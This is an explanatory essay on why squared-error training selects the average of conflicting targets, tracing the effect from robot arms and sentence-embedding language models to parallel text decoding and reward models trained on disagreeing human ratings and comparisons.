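# Does squared-error training on ambiguous human preferences produce averaged behaviour?

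## What squared error makes a model predict

Squared error is a standard loss for training a model to predict a number. It is the square of the difference between the prediction and the target, averaged over the data. When the same input occurs with several different targets, the model that minimises this loss predicts their average. This is often what one wants, but not when a driver can safely pass an obstacle on either the left, at position −1, or the right, at +1. A model that minimises squared error on equal numbers of both manoeuvres steers to 0 and hits the obstacle.

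Developers of AI assistants also train models on human judgements that disagree. A *reward model* learns from these judgements to score responses numerically. A *policy* is the model that produces the behaviour, whether a robot's action or an assistant's reply, and developers commonly train it towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Some of these methods minimise squared error, and others use different losses that also yield an average. Disagreement among people could therefore produce the assistant's equivalent of driving into the obstacle, an *averaged output* that lies between the acceptable answers and satisfies none of the intents behind them. Whether this happens depends largely on which quantity the training averages.

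### The minimiser is the conditional mean

Fix one input $x$, and let $Y$ be the target, which varies from one example to the next. Write $m$ for the mean of $Y$ given $x$, and suppose the model predicts some number $c$. Then

$$E[(c-Y)^2] = E[((c-m)-(Y-m))^2] = (c-m)^2 + E[(Y-m)^2].$$

The cross term, $-2(c-m)\,E[Y-m]$, vanishes because $Y-m$ averages to zero. The last term is the variance of the targets, which doesn't depend on the prediction. The remaining term, $(c-m)^2$, is zero when $c=m$ and positive otherwise. So the best prediction is the *conditional mean*, the average of all targets that occur with that input. For vectors, the same argument applies to each coordinate.

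In *Mixture Density Networks*, Bishop (1994) derives the same result for neural networks, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. With less of either, a network only approximates the mean. The derivation does not require the targets to follow a bell curve, so least squares cannot be used to distinguish a bell curve from any other distribution with the same mean and variance, including one with two peaks and nothing between them.

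Suppose 70% of drivers go right and 30% go left. The mean is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. Predicting 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 1.4² = 0.84, while always predicting +1 has an expected loss of 0.3 × 2² = 1.2. If the obstacle fills the road from −0.5 to 0.5, a car at 0.4 hits it, even though that prediction has the lower loss. A model that imitated the drivers perfectly, going right at random 70% of the time, would have an even higher expected loss of 1.68. This is twice the variance of the drivers' choices, because the model's own random choice adds the same variance again.

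More data does not help, because a model trained on a larger sample still predicts the mean. Huang (2026) shows this in *Resolving Multi-Modal Regression by Difference-Quotient-Based Clustering*, using synthetic data with five *modes*, or separate clusters of acceptable answers to an input. Five fixed random networks supplied five different outputs for each input, and Huang measured the squared distance from a model's prediction to the nearest of the five. For an ordinary squared-error network, that distance stayed between 1.30 and 1.41 as the training set grew from 400 to 2,500 examples. When Huang also supplied the true mode labels in training, the distance fell to about 0.09 at 2,500 examples.

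### What other losses select

Other losses have different minimisers. Zero-one error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Cross-entropy applies to models that output probabilities, and is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer that occurred.

| Loss | Best prediction | 70% at +1, 30% at −1 | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 0.4 | 0 |
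| Absolute error | Median | +1 | Anything from −1 to +1 |
| Zero-one error | Most common answer | +1 | Either side |
| Cross-entropy | Whole distribution | +1 with probability 0.7, −1 with 0.3 | Half and half |

Absolute error avoids the obstacle in the 70:30 case but not reliably with an even split, where every position from −1 to +1 has an expected error of exactly 1, whether it is a safe pass or the obstacle. Zero-one error needs categories, or at least a tolerance, because two continuous measurements almost never match exactly.

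Cross-entropy recovers the whole distribution only if the model can express it. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) make this point about robots that learn by copying demonstrations. If the model's output is a single bell curve, maximising the probability of the data centres the curve on the mean of the modes, which typically lies outside all of them.

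Whether the mean is a good prediction depends on the loss used to score it. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that a "best" prediction is meaningless until someone specifies either the loss or the feature of the distribution they want. He simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew the process that generated the prices forecast its true mean, while a pessimist forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97).

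Nor is squared error alone in selecting the mean. Gneiting restates a theorem that Savage proved in 1971: under mild smoothness conditions, the losses that the mean minimises are exactly the *Bregman functions*,

$$S(x,y) = \varphi(y) - \varphi(x) - \varphi'(x)(y-x),$$

where $x$ is now the prediction, $y$ the outcome and $\varphi$ a convex function. Taking $\varphi(x)=x^2$ gives squared error back. The family also includes the losses that reward honest probability forecasts of a yes-or-no event, logarithmic loss among them, because the probability of an event is the mean of a variable that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. So a developer who replaces squared error with logarithmic loss on yes-or-no judgements has not stopped the averaging. What changes is the arithmetic by which the model approaches the same average.

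### Variance within modes and between them

A leftover loss of 0.84 does not by itself reveal a problem, since the same figure could come from drivers who all go the same way and merely differ in how wide they swing. The law of total variance separates the two cases. Let $M$ be the mode to which a target belongs. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M,x)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid M,x]).$$

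The first term on the right is the variance within modes, and the second is the variance between the modes' centres. If drivers on each side vary around −1 or +1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is still 0.84, for a total of 0.85. On an open field with no obstacle, drivers might form one broad cluster whose variance is also 0.85. The least achievable loss is the same in both cases, but on the open field the average is an ordinary place to drive, so only the variance between modes indicates that the model is averaging across intents.

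The split requires a clear definition of a mode. In Datres and colleagues' definition, the valid actions for an observation fall into finitely many sets, with a gap of positive width between any two. Real preferences are often less clearly separated, and where clusters merge, the split depends on where the analyst sets the boundary.

A large spread between modes is a warning sign, but the middle is sometimes acceptable. If one diner likes mild food and another likes it very hot, both may eat something medium. The medium dish is a *compromise*, an output that is nobody's first choice but that everyone finds acceptable. Ghahramani (1994), in *Solving inverse problems using an EM approach to density estimation*, explains that the least-squares answer may fall outside the set of right answers when that set is non-convex, meaning that a straight line between two right answers can leave the set.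 For example, a straight line from the left of the obstacle to the right passes through the obstacle.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation*, use the variance split to argue for robot policies that first choose a mode and then fill in the details. They point out that once the mode is known, the variance between modes drops out of the minimum achievable squared error. This is true when the known mode is the one the demonstrator chose, but a policy that has to pick a mode from the observation alone will sometimes pick a different one. In the 70:30 case, always going right gives an expected squared error of 1.2, compared with 0.84 for predicting the average, even though going right is better driving. Low squared error against human demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that a model has avoided averaging, and one has to check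 whether its outputs work.

### Inverse kinematics and mixture density networks

The problem is much older than AI assistants, and its classic example is the robot arm. An arm's joint angles determine where its hand ends up, but the reverse problem, *inverse kinematics*, often has several answers because different joint angles can bring the hand to the same place. Ghahramani credits Jordan and Rumelhart with pointing out in 1992 that this ambiguity sets a lower limit on the error of any method that fits the joint angles directly by least squares.

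Bishop's demonstration uses an arm with two links, which can reach many positions with its elbow either up or down. The two elbow angles for such a position always average to 180 degrees, which is a straight arm. Bishop trained an ordinary network on 1,000 examples with squared error. For positions with two solutions, the network straightened the arm, as expected from the algebra, so the hand landed at the outer edge of its reach.

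Bishop's remedy, the *mixture density network*, outputs a distribution instead of a point. The network uses the input to compute a weight, a centre and a width for each of several bell curves. Training maximises the probability of the observed targets under the weighted sum of the curves. The centre of the curve with the largest weight determines how the arm moves. With two curves, the root-mean-square error in the hand's position was 0.0053, compared with 0.0578 for least squares.

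Representing the distribution isn't enough to prevent averaging, because someone can still take its overall mean at the end, which discards the information about the right answers. Ghahramani fitted a mixture of 60 bell curves to the movements of a three-joint arm and then read out the same mixture in different ways. Taking the mixture's mean gave a root-mean-square reaching error of 1.128, hardly better than the 1.211 of an ordinary least-squares network. A random draw from the mixture gave 0.247, and choosing the most probable curve and taking that curve's mean gave 0.134.

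Another of Ghahramani's experiments is closer to learning from human preferences. Four sensors measured a room containing two objects, but the training data gave the position of only one. He notes that a regression on such data would always detect a single object somewhere between the two. Several answers were possible here because information was missing, whereas in the arm example the cause was spare joints. Data on human judgements usually lack information too, since they include the prompt and the verdict but seldom what the person meant or who the person was. *Hidden context* is anything that affects a judgement but isn't available to the model.

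### Answers that come in categories

Positions on a road and elbow angles have midpoints, but a model may instead have to choose between two buttons, left and right. The usual encoding is a *one-hot* label, a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other, so left is (1, 0) and right is (0, 1). The proof above applies to each coordinate, and the mean of a quantity that is either 1 or 0 is the frequency of the 1s. If 70% of drivers go right, the prediction that minimises squared error is (0.3, 0.7), the class probabilities.

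Forecasters call squared error on such labels the *Brier score*. Bishop also derives this result and shows that cross-entropy leads to the same probabilities. The model averages here too, but it averages indicators of which button people pressed, and their average is meaningful because it gives a probability for each button.

The system must still turn the probabilities into an action. Ghahramani advises taking the mean if one wants the probabilities and sampling if one wants an output from the discrete set. Sampling presses left 30% of the time and right 70% of the time, and never anything in between. Always taking the most probable class presses right every time, which Bishop notes makes the fewest errors. Either method can give a driver an answer they didn't want. A sampled answer agrees with a randomly chosen driver 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and the majority answer agrees 70% of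 the time. But even a mismatched answer is usable and is one that some people wanted, whereas nobody wanted the averaged output.

Squared error can also average discrete answers if the model predicts their code numbers. Suppose left is coded as 1, straight on as 2 and right as 3, and 30% of the answers are left and 70% are right. The mean code is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4, which rounds to 2, so the car drives straight into the obstacle. If right is coded as 2 and straight on as 3 instead, the mean is 1.7, which also rounds to 2, but the car now goes right. An arbitrary choice of numbering therefore determines whether the car crashes. Averaging codes makes sense only when the order and spacing of the categories are meaningful, as with grades, and even then people may disagree about how far apart the grades are.

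### Where the average lands

Human judgements of an assistant's replies can conflict for several reasons. A request may be unclear; for example, "make this shorter" could mean trimming a sentence or cutting the text in half. Different people may want different things from the same clear request. Some judgements are mistakes, caused by misreading a reply or clicking the wrong option. Datres and colleagues give an overlapping list for robot demonstrations, which includes different styles among experts, equally good choices, and factors missing from the observation, but not error.

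Squared error treats all of these alike. Given one target of +1 and one of −1 for the same input, it leads to the same prediction whether two people wanted different things or one of them made a mistake. If the conflict comes from mistakes that don't all go in the same direction, averaging is the right response because the mistakes cancel. If people wanted different things, the effect depends on where the average falls.

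In the driver's case, the model's output is the action itself, so squared error averages actions, and the average of two good actions may be a bad one.

A reward model averages *scores* instead. Suppose passengers rate the driver's options, each giving 1 to their favourite side, 0 to the other side and −10 to the middle, which causes a collision. If 70% favour the right, the average scores are 0.7 for right, 0.3 for left and −10 for the middle, so a policy that maximises the average score goes right. An option's average value over people or intents is its *expected utility*. Maximising it selects one of the options rather than blending them. If the driver can also stop until someone clears the road, and every passenger rates that at 0.8, the policy stops. Stopping is a compromise, but the policy chooses it because people rated it highly, not because it lies halfway between two other actions.

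One limit of this reassurance is that the passengers who favour the left never get their way. The average is also meaningful only for options that people have judged. If nobody rated the middle of the road, the model estimates its score from nearby cases, and the estimate may be too high. Finally, a reward model that learns from comparisons may not recover expected utility at all. When the comparisons depend on hidden context, it can rank options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer an option to the others.

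Finally, the averaged quantity can be a *log-probability ratio*. Some methods train the policy directly, without a separate reward model, and compare it with a *reference model*, which is the language model before preference training. The log-probability ratio is the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's probability for the same response. Some of these methods use squared error to push such ratios, or differences between them, towards target values. If 70% of the targets for a response are +1 and 30% are −1, the best fit is again 0.4, which makes the response about 1.5 times as probable as it was under the reference model. In the car example, a value of 0.4 meant hitting the obstacle, but here it changes only how often the policy gives the response, not the response's wording.

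## Text predicted as vectors and text predicted as words

A model can predict a sentence as a series of words or as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the sentence's meaning. Only vectors can be averaged, so text allows a comparison of both kinds of prediction on the same content. This comparison comes from research on text prediction, not human preferences. The targets were the next sentences in stories, articles and web pages, and they conflict because similar passages can continue in different ways.

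### Meta's Large Concept Model

*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model from Meta that writes a whole sentence at a time. The model uses two existing networks, the SONAR encoder and decoder. The encoder turns a sentence into a fixed-length vector, called its *embedding*, and the decoder turns an embedding back into words. Sentences with very similar meanings have embeddings close together. The Large Concept Model reads the embeddings of the sentences so far and predicts the next embedding, which the decoder turns into words. The encoder and decoder stay fixed while the model is trained.

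The simplest version, Base-LCM, outputs one vector and minimises its squared distance to the embedding of the sentence that followed. The best vector is therefore the average of the embeddings of all the possible next sentences. If a character opens a letter, the next sentence may bring good news or bad. The average of those two embeddings may not be the embedding of any sensible sentence, but the decoder will still turn it into words.

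Meta's researchers compared Base-LCM with four alternatives of about the same size (1.6 billion parameters), trained on the same web text. One-Tower and Two-Tower are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it into an embedding over 40 steps. Quant-LCM-d and Quant-LCM-c build an embedding by adding one vector from each of 64 *codebooks*, which are finite lists of reference vectors, going from coarse to fine. Quant-LCM-d is trained with cross-entropy to predict which entry comes next. Quant-LCM-c is trained with squared error to predict a continuous vector, which it then replaces with a nearby entry. The researchers also trained smaLlama, an ordinary language model with 1.4 billion parameters, on the same text. It predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

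| Model | Distance to true next embedding | Distance after decoding and re-encoding | Fit with context | Coherence of stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 0.204 | 0.261 | −0.105 | 0.482 |
| One-Tower | 0.279 | 0.273 | 1.110 | 0.968 |
| Two-Tower | 0.265 | 0.261 | 1.134 | 0.938 |
| Quant-LCM-c | 0.279 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0.847 |
| Quant-LCM-d | 0.270 | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.704 |
| smaLlama | – | – | – | 0.984 |

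The first three columns come from C4, a collection of web pages. "Fit with context" measures how much more predictable the new sentence is to GPT-2, a small language model, when the model is also given the ten sentences before it. The last column gives scores from 0 to 1 on a separate test, run after further training on story writing.

Base-LCM came closest to the true embedding, as expected, since it was trained to do that. It lost this advantage once the decoder had turned its vectors into words and the encoder had turned those words back into vectors. Its distance from the true embedding rose from 0.204 to 0.261, which suggests that the original vectors were not close to the embedding of any real sentence. The decoded sentences had almost nothing to do with the text before them. Bishop's least-squares network failed in a similar way when it straightened the robot arm, which minimised the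 error but produced a useless prediction.

Barrault and colleagues hypothesise that averaging is the explanation, but their measures do not directly test whether Base-LCM's vectors lay between the embeddings of several plausible continuations. Another possible cause is that SONAR embeddings can be fragile, so that a small change to the vector drastically changes the decoded sentence. Any imprecise prediction might then be garbled, even with only one sensible continuation. Imprecision alone is a poor explanation, though, because the diffusion models' vectors were further from the true embedding and still decoded into coherent text.

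A second experiment fits the averaging hypothesis better. The researchers varied how much of its training Two-Tower spent at each noise level, then measured how often the true next sentence was closer to the prediction than other sentences in the batch. The version whose predictions were closest to the true sentence (an average distance of 0.252) scored 70.6%, while the version whose predictions were furthest away (0.307) scored 80.3%. Averaging would produce this pattern, because an averaged prediction is fairly close to the right sentence but also to many wrong ones.

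However, squared error alone does not explain Base-LCM's poor results. Quant-LCM-c also minimises squared error, and it mostly did better than Quant-LCM-d, which uses cross-entropy, though Quant-LCM-d fit the context slightly better on a set of short stories. The diffusion models also train with squared error, as they learn to predict the clean embedding from a noisy copy.

These models differ from Base-LCM in an important way, because they can select one continuation during generation. If Quant-LCM-c's first prediction falls halfway between two codebook entries, the model replaces it with one of them, unless a third entry is closer, and the remaining steps refine that choice. In the diffusion models, the random starting noise can push the result towards one continuation. Base-LCM outputs the average and has no later step that could select one.

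Another remedy is to keep the vectors and change the loss. In *SONAR-LLM*, Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) train a model that still predicts SONAR embeddings, but they apply cross-entropy to the words that the fixed decoder produces from them. A vector near two good answers therefore scores well only if it leads the decoder to give the actual words a high probability. They report competitive text quality for models of 39 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

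### Models that predict over a learned codebook

Two language models from 2026 also predict vectors, but they learn the vector space and its codebooks during training instead of using an existing space such as SONAR. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConceptLM. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2026) followed with a larger model, which has 8.9 billion parameters. In both models, a "concept" is the average of the model's internal states over a short run of tokens, four in ConceptLM's main experiments. The models split each concept vector into segments and learn a separate codebook for each segment.

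The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* explains why the prediction goes through a codebook. A model trained by plain regression could output any vector at all. The loss would measure how far that vector was from the target but would not define which vectors counted as valid concepts. So the model instead assigns a probability $\pi_n$ to each codebook entry $e_n$ and outputs

$$\hat{c} = \sum_n \pi_n e_n .$$

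This is the expected entry. Selecting a single entry would be a discrete step, which gradients cannot pass through directly. Both models then minimise the squared error between $\hat{c}$ and the actual next concept.

Suppose the next concept is equally likely to be $e_1$ or $e_2$, and the distance between them is $D$. If the model gives each entry a probability of one half, it outputs the midpoint. As in the driver's case, the midpoint has a lower expected loss, $D^2/4$, than putting all the probability on one entry, which gives $D^2/2$. Training therefore favours the midpoint, even though it is generally not in the codebook. The restriction rules out vectors far from every entry but still allows vectors between entries, so a driver whose codebook contained only "left" and "right" could still steer into the obstacle.

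The midpoint does little visible harm here because no decoder turns it directly into text. Both models add the predicted concept to their token-level states and then predict the next token with cross-entropy. The token predictor can use a midpoint as a signal that two continuations are likely, and the choice of the next word then selects one of them.

In the 774-million-parameter comparison, ConceptLM averaged 44.0% over nine tasks, against 42.8% for a GPT-2 model with extra layers to match its size. NCP-ArchPreview beat OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on the same data, by 2.45 points on average, though its larger size may account for part of that lead. It nearly matched the training loss of an ordinary model of its own size while using 85% of the computation. These results are evidence against serious damage from averaging, but they do not measure how often the predicted concepts are midpoints.

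*Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies squared error to vectors at a similar scale, in NVIDIA models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each word has a vector of 16 numbers on the surface of a sphere. At each noise level, the model computes a probability for every word and averages the word vectors, weighted by those probabilities. When two words are equally likely, the average falls inside the sphere, where there are no words. But the model uses the average only to guide the next refinement step, and at the end it outputs the most probable word at each position. The team reports that these models beat comparable token-based models on standard mathematics and coding benchmarks.

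### How word-by-word generation commits to an answer

Ordinary language models generate text *autoregressively*: they predict one token, add it to the text, and use the longer text to predict the next. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y_1,\dots,y_T$, this corresponds to

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x).$$

Cross-entropy trains each of these factors to match how often each token follows that particular beginning.

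If half the training examples translate "Thank you" into German as "Danke schön" and half as "Vielen Dank", a model that fits the data gives "Danke" and "Vielen" a probability of one half each as the first word. If it samples "Danke", that word becomes part of the input for the second prediction. The model then predicts "schön", which always follows "Danke" in the training data, and so produces one complete translation. As with one-hot labels, the model has averaged indicators of which word people used, and sampling turns that average into a single choice.

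The same reasoning applies to example replies that people write for an assistant. If half the writers answer one reading of a request and half answer another, a model that fits their replies exactly will produce one kind of reply or the other, though it may pick the reading the user did not mean. If the writers hedge or blend the two readings, the model will learn to do that too. Training on preferences then changes how likely the model is to give each reply, and experiments on next-sentence prediction do not test that effect. Even after this training, the model can settle on one answer if it samples a word and takes that word into account when it writes the next.

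### What happens when the words are independent

Cross-entropy is not enough without this conditioning. To make translation faster, Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, designed a model that predicts all the words of a sentence at the same time. In the basic form of such a model, each word depends on the source sentence but not on the other words of the translation. Gu and colleagues compare this to a panel of translators who each supply one word without knowing what the others have chosen.

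"Thank you" is their example too. They also include the one-word translation "Danke", but the arithmetic is easier in the version from *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (2022), which has only "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank", equally likely. The first word is then "Danke" or "Vielen" with equal probability, and the second is "schön" or "Dank" with equal probability. Independent sampling gives four combinations, each a quarter of the time:

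| | schön | Dank |
|---|---|---|
| **Danke** | Danke schön (correct) | Danke Dank (wrong) |
| **Vielen** | Vielen schön (wrong) | Vielen Dank (correct) |

Half the samples are wrong. If the two answers were four words long and differed in every position, only one sample in eight would match one of them. Every word in a wrong sample comes from a correct translation, so the sample is not a midpoint. But like an averaged output, the whole phrase matches neither intended answer. ConceptLM could have the same problem if it sampled codebook entries instead of averaging them, because it predicts each segment of a concept separately.

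Better predictions of the individual words do not remove the fault. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) contains a proof that splits the error of parallel prediction into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathrm{TC}(Y)+\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,Q_i).$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution over whole answers, $Q$ is the model's distribution, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The sum on the right is the error in the individual positions, which training can reduce to zero. The other term, the *total correlation*, measures how strongly the words depend on each other, and a model that predicts the words independently cannot reduce it. In the "Thank you" example, the total correlation is one bit, because choosing between the two whole translations takes one bit of information and choosing the two words separately takes two.

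Choosing the most probable word at each position does not solve the problem either. Suppose 40% of translators write "Vielen Dank", 35% "Danke schön" and 25% "Danke sehr". The most common first word is "Danke" (60%), and the most common second word is "Dank" (40%). Together they make "Danke Dank", which none of the translators wrote.

Gu and colleagues used two main remedies. Their model first predicts how many German words each English word will produce, and all positions share this plan. But "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" can follow from the same plan, so the ambiguity remains. They therefore also trained the model on translations written by an ordinary autoregressive model, which translates a given sentence the same way every time. This removes much of the disagreement from the data, but the new targets are worse than the originals. The best version scored only 2.0 points below the autoregressive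 model on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

### Diffusion language models that fill in several tokens at once

The issue has returned with masked diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill in several per step to save time. The model conditions on tokens from earlier steps but predicts the tokens within a step independently. *Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference* (2026) describes combinations such as "Los Diego" as a common error. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt whose answer is either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", where parallel decoding makes "Harry Wars" the most likely result.

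Recent studies largely agree on the source of these errors. *ParallelBench* (2025) attributes them to dependencies between tokens that the model treats as independent, and argues that even an optimally designed model would face this limit. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes them to the form of the output, not to limited network capacity. The studies disagree somewhat about whether this is the whole explanation. *Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (2026), subtitled "Factorization Alone Is Not the Problem", also examines the role of the training objective, but it accepts that choosing the most probable token separately at each position can produce invalid combinations.

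The simplest way to limit the errors is to fill in fewer tokens per step. *Locally Coherent Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, in practice, models must fill in only a few at a time to reach competitive accuracy, which gives up much of the potential speed gain from parallel decoding. Another approach is to choose which tokens to fill in together. *DOS* (2026) argues that parallel decoding can recover the correct distribution if the tokens in each step are independent of one another, given the text already in place. For "Thank you", that means choosing the first word before the second, because the second is no longer ambiguous once "Danke" is in place.

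*Factorization-Error-Free Discrete Diffusion Language Model via Speculative Decoding* (2026) instead changes the predictor so that each token depends on the tokens recovered before it. This restores the conditioning that ordinary language models have.

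## Scores averaged over people the model cannot tell apart

A reward model averages scores, not replies, so disagreement among raters changes how it ranks the replies. The ranking depends on whether the raters gave ratings or compared replies.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out the theory for both cases. They write $u(a,z)$ for the *utility* of a reply $a$, meaning how good it is, when the hidden context is $z$. The hidden context might be who the rater is, which of two objectives the rater had in mind, a fact the rater knew that was missing from the model's input, or a lapse of attention. The reward model receives only $a$, so it must give each reply a single score, whatever the value of $z$.

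If raters report utilities directly and the model minimises squared error, the proof about conditional means applies to each reply separately. The best score for a reply $a$ is its expected utility, $\bar u(a)=E_z[u(a,z)]$.

### Comparisons and the Borda count

Developers more often ask raters which of two replies is better. They usually fit the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the chance that $a$ beats $b$ depends on the difference between their scores:

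$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\sigma(r(a)-r(b)),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training fits the scores $r$ that make the observed choices most probable. This treats all the raters as one person who sometimes errs. When raters want different things, there may be no set of scores that reproduces all their choices, and the best fit is a blend of their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank replies by their Borda count. The Borda count of a reply $a$ is the average, over all replies $b$, of the share $p(a,b)$ of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$.

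The proof is short in the version by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that treats preference training as a form of voting. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_b \sigma(r(a)-r(b))$$

for $n$ replies. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every reply, so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, before Bradley and Terry.

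Bradley-Terry training also averages, as one would expect from a logarithmic loss on yes-or-no judgements. But it averages votes, and a vote counts as 1 or 0 however strongly the rater feels. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, regression averages raters' utilities for a reply, while Bradley-Terry training in effect averages the reply's percentile in each rater's ranking of all the replies. A rater's favourite reply has the same percentile whether the rater adores it or only narrowly prefers it to the rest.

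The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every reply. Real reward models use the same parameters to score all replies, which can cause a different kind of error. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can give the lower score to a reply that every rater preferred.

### When the two rankings agree

Each utility is the average plus a deviation, $u(a,z)=\bar u(a)+\varepsilon(a)$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons and regression produce the same ranking if the deviations are independent across replies and all follow the same distribution. (The proof also requires a technical condition, that the difference between two deviations can be arbitrarily close to zero.) Independence means that a rater who likes one reply more than most people do is no more likely than anyone else to like another reply.

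Misclicks and passing moods fit this description fairly well, so comparisons handle them about as well as ratings do. Lasting differences in taste do not fit it, because someone who likes one long reply will probably like others. A set of replies in which one is much more divisive than the rest does not fit it either.

It might seem enough for the majority to prefer the reply with the higher expected utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a counterexample:

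| Reply | Utility | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

In this example, the hidden context is a single number between 0 and 1, and the 10% of people whose utility for b is 1 are among the 40% whose utility for a is 0. Reply a beats both b and c by 60% to 40%, and it has the highest expected utility. Yet b has a higher Borda count than a because it beats c by 90% to 10%. Without c in the data, a would have the highest Borda count.

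### Strong minorities and extreme ratings

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an assistant that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else.

Suppose that 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and the other 20%, who are low-income, gain 20. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2, so regression on utility gives a higher score to an answer that includes the information. If students instead vote between answers with and without it, 80% vote against including it, and the fitted score difference is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4. If the low-income students gained 200, the average would rise to +39.2, but the fitted difference would still be −1.4.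 Some developers, as Halpern and colleagues note, also reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before training, which here would remove the 20%'s votes from the data.

This calculation assumes that students always choose what is better for them. If each student instead chooses at random according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, those who lose 1 pick the information 27% of the time, and those who gain 20 pick it almost every time. Its share is then 0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2, or about 42%. It still loses, but by less, because people with mild preferences vote inconsistently. The model therefore receives some evidence of intensity, but a gain of 200 would look the same as a gain of 20, since those students already choose the information nearly every time.

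Regression does better in this example because it takes into account how much a minority has at stake. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A rating can be extreme because the rater needs something badly, uses large numbers freely, or wants to sway the result. If the high-income students reported −10 instead of −1, the average would fall to −4 and the model would leave the information out, even though no one could tell from the ratings alone whether the −10 was honest.

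A bounded scale limits exaggeration, but it also hides how strong some preferences really are. Suppose the students rate from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. The majority gives the information a 2 and the minority gives it the maximum, 5. The average is 2.6, below neutral, so a model trained by regression now withholds the information too. Reward models trained on real ratings mostly use scales like this.

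Averaging also requires that one person's unit of utility mean the same as another's. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) connects this to Arrow's theorem, the result that no voting procedure satisfies a few basic conditions of efficiency and fairness. The paper cites 1977 work showing that this impossibility depends on treating utilities only as rankings that cannot be compared between people. Once some comparison is possible, averaging becomes a legitimate rule.

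*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives a different argument for averaging. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores does not affect that group's choices, so it should not change how the combined scores rank the replies. Summing the groups' scores meets this requirement, because every reply's total moves by the same amount, but maximising the score of the worst-off group may not. The paper proves that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums meet it. However, it assumes that all groups are equally consistent in their choices for a given difference in utility, which gives their utilities a common unit from the start.

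Comparisons avoid the problem of units, but people can still manipulate them. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Counting pairwise wins gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so a policy trained on these comparisons leans towards red, although a majority put blue first. If those three falsely ranked red last, the count would be blue 6, green 5 and red 4, and the policy would lean towards blue. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive to misreport. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences.

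### Three answers and two intents

The difference matters most when a request is ambiguous. Suppose it has two readings, and half the users intend each. Answer A fits the first reading, B fits the second, and C addresses both. Every user ranks the answer to their own reading first and C second.

| Answer | Rating by first group | Rating by second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3 |
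| B | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| C, if it covers both well | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C, if it covers both badly | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If users always choose the answer they rate higher, every comparison is a tie, with half preferring A to B, half A to C, and half B to C. The quality of C does not affect these votes. All three answers have the same Borda count and receive the same score, so training the policy on the reward model does not favour any of them. Training the policy directly on the comparisons produces the same tie.

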